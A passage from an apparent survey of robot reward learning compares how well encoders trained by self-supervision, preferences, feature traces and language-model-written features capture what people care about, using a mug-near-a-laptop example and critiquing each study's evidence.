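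### Counting where a movement leads

Predicting one step ahead says little about where a movement ends up. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use an encoder based on successor measures, which count the states a robot will visit. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. The successor measure of a state x is

M(s, a, x) = expected value of Σ γ^t × (1 if the robot is in x at step t, otherwise 0)

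The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later visits count less. To find the value of the action, the robot multiplies each count by the reward r(x) for being in that state and adds up the results:

value(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × r(x)

In a toy version of the mug example, γ is 0.5. The direct route goes from the counter, over the laptop, to the desk, where the mug stays. The detour has two steps beside the laptop instead of one above it.

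| Route | Counter | Over the laptop | Beside the laptop | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Suppose the desk has a reward of 1. With a full mug, the space over the laptop has a reward of −4, so the direct route is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the detour 0.25, and the robot takes the detour. With an espresso, the space over the laptop has a reward of 0, so the direct route is worth 0.5 and the robot goes straight across. The counts are the same in both cases, and the robot can learn them before anyone states a preference.

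A table of counts can't cover continuous states, so Yang and colleagues approximate each count as a product of two embeddings, F(s, a, z) · B(x). B encodes states, and z is a list of numbers that specifies the task. Training keeps B's outputs roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale. Under that condition, the reward for task z is B(x) · z, so z contains the weights of a linear reward head on top of B. The robot learns F, B and a policy that works with any z from unlabeled recordings. When it receives preference answers, it only has to find the z that makes them most probable, and it can then act immediately. With B frozen, this is SIRL's two-stage design, except that the encoder is trained on recordings instead of similarity answers.

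Yang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps adjusting F and B to the preference answers for each task. They used 16 simulated tasks, four for each of four bodies, with 5 million recorded steps per body and 2,000 simulated preference answers per task. The average scores, on a scale that runs to about 1,000, were:

| Body | Best of five earlier methods | Frozen encoder | Encoder adjusted to each task |
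|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving through a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The frozen score for the cheetah is the average of its four task scores. The paper prints 345, which doesn't match them.

The frozen encoder's results are the evidence about transfer, because one encoder served four tasks and only z changed. It beat the earlier methods on three of the four bodies. Adjusting the encoder improved every average, but the robot then has a separate encoder for each task. SIRL's encoder, by contrast, did better frozen. The maze results show that the method depends on its recordings, which rarely reached the bottom-right room. When the goal was there, even the adjusted version scored only 6.

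Reducing the preference answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered the adjusted version's score on the four-legged robot by only about 10%. The results with human labels were more modest. On two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen, the method scored 70 and 89, while the better of two earlier methods scored 76 and 75. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70%.

### One encoder for 30 users

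In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a company with many users who want different things. The company may be unable to check a separate policy for every user, particularly for a medical device such as a powered exoskeleton, but a single policy would neglect users with less common preferences. Their method, PREC, learns a small number of rewards, each for a group of users with similar preferences.

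In PREC, users label short trajectories as good or bad. PREC first pools the recorded trajectories of all users, without the labels, and trains an encoder to predict how the state will change in the next step. It then freezes the encoder and trains two, three or five reward heads on top of it, one for each group of users. This training alternates between assigning each user to the head that best fits their labels and retraining each head mainly on the labels of its own users.

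Suppose one group's head gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 0.7, and another group's head gives each a probability of 0.6. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of the first group are (0.7 / 0.6)^50, or about 2,200 to 1. Fifty labels may therefore be plenty to find the right group, even if they are too few to train a reward from scratch.

Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each, on four walking and running robots. The users differed in how they weighed three features, such as posture, direction and speed. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users better than either one shared reward or 30 separate ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. These advantages largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

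The grouping accounts for some of this success, so the researchers also replaced the encoder with an ordinary network to test how much the encoder contributed. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.64 on a one-legged hopper but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on a two-legged cheetah.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to SIRL's goal of one frozen encoder for people who want different things. But all the users cared about the same three features, and the encoder was trained on their own trajectories. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

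### What self-supervision can miss

An encoder that predicts motion is likely to retain the simulated users' features, because they all describe the robot's own motion. A laptop that lies in a different place on the table each day is a harder case. It doesn't move during a trajectory, and it doesn't affect the arm's motion unless they collide. An encoder that only has to predict changes in the state can therefore discard the laptop's position, and no reward head could then recover it.

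Other self-supervised objectives encourage the encoder to keep the laptop's position. If the laptop is on the left, the robot will not reach a state where the laptop is on the right, so the successor measure depends on the laptop's position. The position also helps the contrastive version of Metcalf and colleagues' method identify the correct next state. But neither objective contains information about how much the laptop matters to the owner. These arguments follow from the training objectives, and none of the three studies tested them. Similarity answers would supply the missing information if the owner calls two trajectories alike because both avoid the laptop.

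### Learning from preferences and undecided answers

An encoder can also be trained on preference answers instead of similarity queries. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds the cases in which a person finds two trajectories too similar to compare. Training moves the embeddings of such pairs together and separates the two trajectories in a clearly answered query. A further loss takes two answered queries at a time. It pulls the two preferred trajectories together, pulls the two rejected ones together, and pushes the preferred ones away from the rejected ones.

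CLARIFY uses these embeddings to choose its next queries, favoring pairs that are far apart because they tend to be easier to compare. Its reward model is a separate network that takes raw states and actions as input, so the results show that the embedding helps select queries, but not whether it is a good basis for learning rewards.

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on nine simulated tasks with 200 to 1,000 queries each. The simulated judge declined to answer when the true rewards were nearly equal. At the lower of two thresholds for declining, CLARIFY had the highest average score on all nine tasks, though some of the leads were small. On a dial-turning task, 76% of CLARIFY's queries received a clear answer, compared with 32% to 47% for three other methods. In a small test with human judges, the researchers gave the labels themselves, 100 in each of three runs. A simulated walker trained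 with CLARIFY scored 421 on average, compared with 266 for a method that asks about the pairs on which its reward models disagree most.

CLARIFY's simulated judge answers "too similar" when two trajectories are about equally good, whether or not they look alike. Like RAPL, CLARIFY can therefore encode trajectories as similar even when they differ in ways a later owner cares about. A real person might decline to choose because two trajectories look alike or because they seem equally good. Asking why would distinguish the two cases, but would add a similarity question to the preference query.

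*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that puts all preferred trajectories into one set and all rejected ones into another instead of comparing them in pairs. In each round of training, SARA randomly splits each set into two subsets and encodes each subset as a single embedding. A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of the two preferred subsets together and pushes them away from those of the rejected subsets. After training, SARA computes one embedding for the whole preferred set. The robot's reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of its trajectory so far.

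A few wrong labels have little effect on the embedding of a whole set, so SARA should be robust to labeling mistakes. Rajaram and colleagues tested this on datasets of 100 or 500 human-labeled pairs, reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that expressed a preference. SARA scored higher than each of three competing methods in 16 to 18 of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four error rates. The reported p-values are below .01, but they overstate the evidence because the same six tasks appear at every error rate. With the original labels, SARA had the highest score on three of the six tasks.

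The scores are weak evidence that a reward is right. SARA's tests used D4RL, a collection of recordings for training robots without further trial and error. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL because robots trained on it can perform well even with a wrong reward. In one of SARA's walking tasks, with 20% of the labels reversed, a competing method learned a reward that had a correlation of 0.11 with the true reward, but the robot still scored 109, almost the same as with the original labels. SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.81 and led to a score of 108. The correlations are therefore better evidence for SARA than the scores are, and SARA's were higher than those of the two competing reward models at every error rate.

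SARA also transferred a preference from one robot to another. Rajaram and colleagues trained it on human preferences about a one-legged hopper, duplicated the leg's data to match the format of a two-legged walker, and used the resulting reward to train the walker. The walker did only slightly worse than when SARA was trained on preferences about walkers. But both robots had to move forward without falling, so the preference did not change. The walker's recordings came from D4RL.

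SARA's embedding may contain little besides the difference between preferred and rejected trajectories. On one hopping task, rewarding the robot for being unlike the rejected set worked as well as rewarding it for being like the preferred set. If members of a household disagreed about how close the robot should get to the laptop, the preferred set would contain both near and far trajectories. Rajaram and colleagues suggest using separate sets for different preferences, such as "preferred and fast" and "preferred and slow", but they tested only one criterion per task.

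### What the benchmarks measure

An encoder that kept only the information needed for the current reward would score perfectly on a benchmark with one preference per task. Most of these benchmarks therefore cannot show whether an encoder has learned what matters to people or only what they want now. Yang and colleagues' frozen encoder and PREC are exceptions, but their tests used simulated preferences about a robot's movement or position. Neither was tested with a person who cared about something the researchers had not planned for.

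The recordings can also matter more than the labels. On the walking task, CLARIFY scored 796 with 200 queries in Mu and colleagues' own test, but 214 with 2,000 queries in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues' recordings came from undirected exploration, in which good walking is probably rare. A home robot's recordings could have similar gaps, so the number of labels a method needed in one study is a poor guide to how many it would need elsewhere.

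### What a fair comparison would hold equal

None of the five studies includes similarity queries. Metcalf and colleagues mention SIRL but note only that it needs extra human feedback. To find out whether that feedback is worth collecting, researchers would have to compare the methods using the same recordings, embedding length and reward head. They should test each encoder both frozen and fine-tuned, since freezing had opposite effects on SIRL and on the method from Yang and colleagues.

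Each method should also get the same amount of human effort. Answering SIRL's 1,000 similarity queries requires people to watch as many trajectories as answering 75 extra preference queries for each of 20 rewards. For a method with 50 answers per task, as in Metcalf and colleagues' low-label tests, another 75 could make a large difference. If each encoder had to serve 200 rewards, the same effort would provide only 7 or 8 extra preference queries per reward.

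Recording data also takes time. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 69 hours to record the 5 million steps that Yang and colleagues used for each body. SIRL's dataset for the arm contained only 210,000 states. A self-supervised method may therefore save human time by using more robot time, so a comparison should report both.

The methods can be combined, so the comparison should include an encoder trained first on recordings and then on similarity answers. This combination hurt SIRL on the arm in 2023, but the first stage was an autoencoder. The test should vary the laptop's position between scenes and include people who disagree about how close the mug may come to the laptop.

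## Features specified by hand, by demonstration or in language

Similarity queries are an alternative to specifying the features directly. An engineer can write the features in advance, or the robot's owner can teach them later by moving the robot's arm or describing them in words. These methods can work with much less input than SIRL, but a person or language model must identify which features the robot is missing.

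### When a hand-written feature is missing

When an engineer writes the features, the robot only has to learn their weights, and sometimes a single push is enough. In a standard method for learning from corrections, the robot compares the features of its planned trajectory with those of the trajectory the push implies, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. If the owner presses the arm 10 cm closer to the table without changing its distance from the laptop, the robot learns to carry the mug lower and does not change the weight on distance from the laptop.

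The same update causes errors when a feature is missing. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person corrected a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the robot's only feature was distance from the table. The robot learned the right weight when the person pushed the arm toward the table. But when the person tried to keep the mug upright, which the robot could not represent, it attributed the corrections to table distance. It changed that feature's weight wrongly, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

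The researchers' remedy is to estimate how well the robot's features explain each push:

confidence = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort with the same effect on the features))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose a push has an effort of 10. If the most efficient push with the same effect on table distance has an effort of 9, the difference is 1. If that more efficient push has an effort of 2, the difference is 8 and the confidence is one eighth as high. A person who wants the mug lower presses straight down, while a person who turns the wrist puts most of the effort into a motion that table distance doesn't measure. When confidence is low, the robot barely changes its weights. In the example, this prevented most of the mistaken learning. The robot still didn't learn to keep the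 mug upright, but low confidence is a sign that it should stop and ask.

The sign is not always reliable. Bobu and Peng point out that an inexperienced person's clumsy pushes can look like evidence of a missing feature. Overlooking a feature that really is missing is harder to detect, because the existing features may happen to explain input that was about something else. In the earlier example where the mug's height was always half its distance from the laptop, a robot with only a height feature could explain every demonstration of avoiding the laptop.

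### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the robot asks the person for feature traces when its confidence is low. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and at other heights. The person never gives the distance as a number. By default, the robot assumes that the feature, here closeness to the laptop, decreases along each trace from about 1 to about 0.

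A small network learns the feature from these orderings, using the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 pairs label the traces' starting values as about equal to one another, and likewise their ending values, because otherwise each trace could have its own scale. In contrast, a SIRL answer gives two comparisons of distances. The pairs within a trace are far from independent, but they show how much information one continuous movement can provide when the person knows what to teach.

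The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the earlier correction it could not explain.

In the first tests, an expert taught a physical arm six features, including distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and whether the mug was upright. Bobu and colleagues checked the learned features on 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. After ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones, and one version worked with the laptop in new positions. The hardest feature, which penalized hitting two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them, was learned only roughly. Spurious correlations made it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, so the researchers made the task easier by giving it only one or the other, whereas SIRL's encoder for the arm received both.

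They then compared FERL with end-to-end reward learning, in which a network learns the features and the reward together from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the robot had one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one. Both methods could use the known features, and the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error also fell steadily with more traces, while the end-to-end method's didn't. Trajectories planned with FERL's rewards were also better.

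The p-values of .0001 or less make this evidence look stronger than it is, because the repeated runs used the same expert's data and the 600 planned trajectories seem to come from only six learned rewards. The comparison does show that ten traces aimed at a missing feature can be more useful than ten demonstrations of the task.

People who were new to the method could also teach features. Because of the pandemic, 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of guiding a real one. They each gave ten traces per feature for three features. Their features had far smaller errors than an untrained network and did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = .096). Rewards built on their features beat end-to-end learning from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, although experts supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights. As in the SIRL study,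 the researchers had told participants what the features were.

Teaching every feature this way is harder than adding one. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach a whole set from scratch, one feature at a time, before the robot learned a reward from demonstrations. FERL did better than end-to-end learning most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation. With feature traces, as with similarity answers, the person also has to give a second kind of input to set the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes feature traces as purely supplementary feedback.

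### The case for not naming features

Two of FERL's inventors, Andreea Bobu and Anca Dragan, later worked on SIRL, which uses another kind of input. In the SIRL paper, Bobu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that people may be unable to break down what they care about into concepts they can teach one at a time. To give a feature trace, a person must know which feature is missing, separate it from the others and find a movement along which it steadily decreases. The FERL paper had already named comfort as a feature that might be too abstract to teach this way. Someone may find an arm's movement unsettling because of some mixture of its speed, posture and approach. They could still recognize that two movements are unsettling in the same way.

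This argument is plausible, but the SIRL user study didn't test it, because anyone can name the two features it used. FERL's participants taught both with ten traces each. Naming has an advantage for features like these, because a trace concerns only one feature and so avoids the trade-off that some SIRL participants found difficult. Similarity queries should be most useful for features that people recognize but can't isolate, so a convincing test would have to include such features.

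### Letting a language model write the features

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to name features. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a person's demonstration and an incomplete set of features. The robot learns the best reward it can from these and plans a trajectory. The language model receives the trajectory, the demonstration and a description of the scene, and proposes the one feature that best explains why the demonstration was better. It then writes code to compute that feature from the robot's state. The robot learns new weights and plans again, and these steps repeat until the trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

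If the owner carries the mug around the laptop but the robot carries it straight across, the difference suggests that distance from the laptop matters. Peng and colleagues also tested giving the model only the task description instead of this comparison, and it produced many irrelevant features.

One of their test environments was the simulated arm from the SIRL study, with the same four features. In each test, one feature mattered and the robot had to discover it. In the results below, the object in question had moved since training. A score of 1 stands for the best possible trajectory and 0 for the worst:

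| Source of the features | Laptop | Table | Mug upright | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model, features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Language model, features only | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Learned from raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| None (random trajectory) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Learning from raw state with a few demonstrations was no better overall than picking a trajectory at random. All three ways of using a language model helped, but ALGAE was clearly best only for the laptop. For the table, its lead was within the margin of error, and for the person, it tied with a language model that had seen no demonstration.

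Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. The tasks were fetching a watering can, watering a plant from the right height and carrying a wet rag around a textbook. ALGAE again beat a language model that wrote the features and weights by itself, by a wider margin than in simulation. In a cluttered room, the language model tended to include the distance to every object in sight among its features.

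In the simulated tests, the program used the true features to compare the robot's plan with the demonstration and decide when to stop adding features. A robot in a home doesn't have the true features, so a person would have to judge whether anything was still missing. ALGAE also works only when the features the language model identifies as important are the ones that matter to the owner.

### Adding, generalizing and removing features

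A method that only adds features can't correct one that is too narrow or was a mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a method called FLEX that lets people fix both problems in words. When the owner types a correction, a language model considers three edits in turn:

- *Add.* If no existing feature covers the correction, the model names a new one and writes code for it. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" leads to a feature for distance from the laptop.
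- *Generalize.* The model infers the purpose of the correction and widens features to match, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
- *Mask.* The model goes through the features one by one and removes those that no longer matter.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers first tested FLEX in a small grid world with seven scenarios, one for each combination of edits. In one version, a robot in a kitchen had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can think of and then masks, and with a single request to the same language model for a complete new list. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1:

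| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | List everything, then mask | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

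The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods limited to one kind of edit unsurprisingly did badly. The single request is a more informative comparison because it could in principle produce every edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that splitting the job into steps makes the language model more reliable.

In 105 separate trials of each edit, adding still failed 8.6% of the time, generalizing 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. FLEX's high scores suggest that many such errors do little harm to the robot's behavior at first, but a wrong feature can remain in the set and cause problems later.

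An owner who watches a robot behave well can't be sure that it has the right features, whichever method taught them. In a second test, a simulated Franka arm carried a cup of coffee, a candle or a bowling ball through five scenes, starting each scene with the features left over from the previous one. In the coffee sequence, the user first asked the robot to go near a bowl, then to protect a laptop, then to forget about the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lay next to the laptop. The robot avoided both, which satisfied the user, but it had a feature only for the laptop. The mistake showed only in the fifth scene, when the laptop was gone and the robot carried the coffee over the phone. Averaged over the three tasks, FLEX scored highly after one or two corrections and continued to do so, while the other methods accumulated spurious features and got worse.

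Twelve people then typed their own corrections for these sequences. The researchers chose the preferences in advance and showed each person the ideal trajectory next to the robot's current one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = .035), for understanding their intent (p = .006) and for not changing things they wanted left alone (p = .047). They rated FLEX significantly above the masking method only for understanding intent (p = .031). Differences in ease of use were not significant.

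The participants saw the robot only in simulation, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. Experts separately recorded demonstrations on a physical Franka, and the researchers combined these with the participants' corrections to learn rewards offline. FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of each sequence. This shows that its features work with real demonstrations and ordinary people's wording, but nobody taught the physical robot in words and then watched it improve.

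### A robot that names what it misunderstands

Named features also let the robot tell a person what it needs to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) presents ASQ, a method for finding features that demonstrations have left unclear. If someone keeps the mug upright every time but passes the laptop at 20, 45 and 70 cm, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the laptop is unimportant to them or they were concentrating on the mug. ASQ flags features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

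The robot treats the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the others, and does the reverse with the original demonstrations. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

Twelve people then taught a physical Franka arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In the second, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants knew all four goals of the task, and the researchers ensured the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not ASQ's ability to identify that feature.

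On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward score rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt (p < .001). The gain is small, and it depends on how the robot used the demonstrations, because only the explanation condition used the special weighting. Without that weighting, the score in the explanation condition also fell, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit came mainly from the robot having information about what each demonstration was about, and there is no clear evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

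The explanation didn't make teaching feel easier, and workload ratings were similar in all conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's own attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Some liked having a concrete way to fix the problem. But even an obvious feature name didn't make clear what people should demonstrate. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people showed it a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could.

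### A sentence or hundreds of answers

Language has large advantages for features that people can describe. One sentence can add a feature, and the owner can read the result and object to it. The feature set is also easy to repair, because a new coded feature leaves the old ones unchanged. Rewards learned earlier still work if the robot gives the new feature a weight of zero. SIRL's encoder doesn't keep features separate in this way, so retraining it to include the tilt of the mug would shift the whole embedding. Every reward head that the household had trained on the old embedding might then need new preference answers.

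Coded features should also transfer well in principle. Code for laptop distance takes the laptop's position as an input, so it works wherever the laptop is. For a different robot arm, the code would have to read the gripper's position from a different part of the robot's state, but the definition of the feature would stay the same. None of these studies tested transfer to another robot.

These advantages require that the owner can say what matters or that the language model can infer it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* notes that what matters to a user may be hard to describe or too much to list, so it also uses changes in people's behavior as a clue. FLEX acknowledges that language models handle common preferences well but personal or counterintuitive ones badly. A model can infer that coffee is bad for a laptop, but not that one mug is a favorite.

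The robot must also be able to measure the feature. FLEX can extend a rule from laptops to phones because the simulation labels both as electronic, and it may generalize only over listed properties. In a home, a vision system would have to supply the labels. Someone would also have to decide which properties to include, which partly brings back the engineer's problem of listing everything in advance.

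With similarity queries, nobody has to describe a feature or write a formula for it, although the information must still be present in the robot's input. However, SIRL needed hundreds of answers in simulation, and the coordinates of its embedding have no names, so an owner can't tell the robot to ignore a particular object, such as a bowl.

None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. SIRL was not compared with features from an engineer, traces or language, and the experiments on FERL, ALGAE, FLEX and ASQ included no encoder trained on similarity answers. One of the SIRL and ALGAE studies measured how accurately the robot predicted preferences, and the other measured how well it planned. Both used the same simulated arm and the same four features, so a direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up in simulation. A comparison with people should include some features that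 are easy to name and some that are not, without telling participants what the features are.

A robot could also combine these approaches. Suppose two trajectories match on every named feature, but the owner consistently judges a third to be more like one than the other. The named features can't account for that answer, so a feature is probably missing. The robot could show the three trajectories to a language model and ask it to name the feature, as ALGAE does with a demonstration and a failed plan. If no proposal fits, the robot could learn the missing feature from further similarity answers while keeping the named ones. None of the studies above tested this combination, but it would reserve the more laborious questions for features that people can't put into words.
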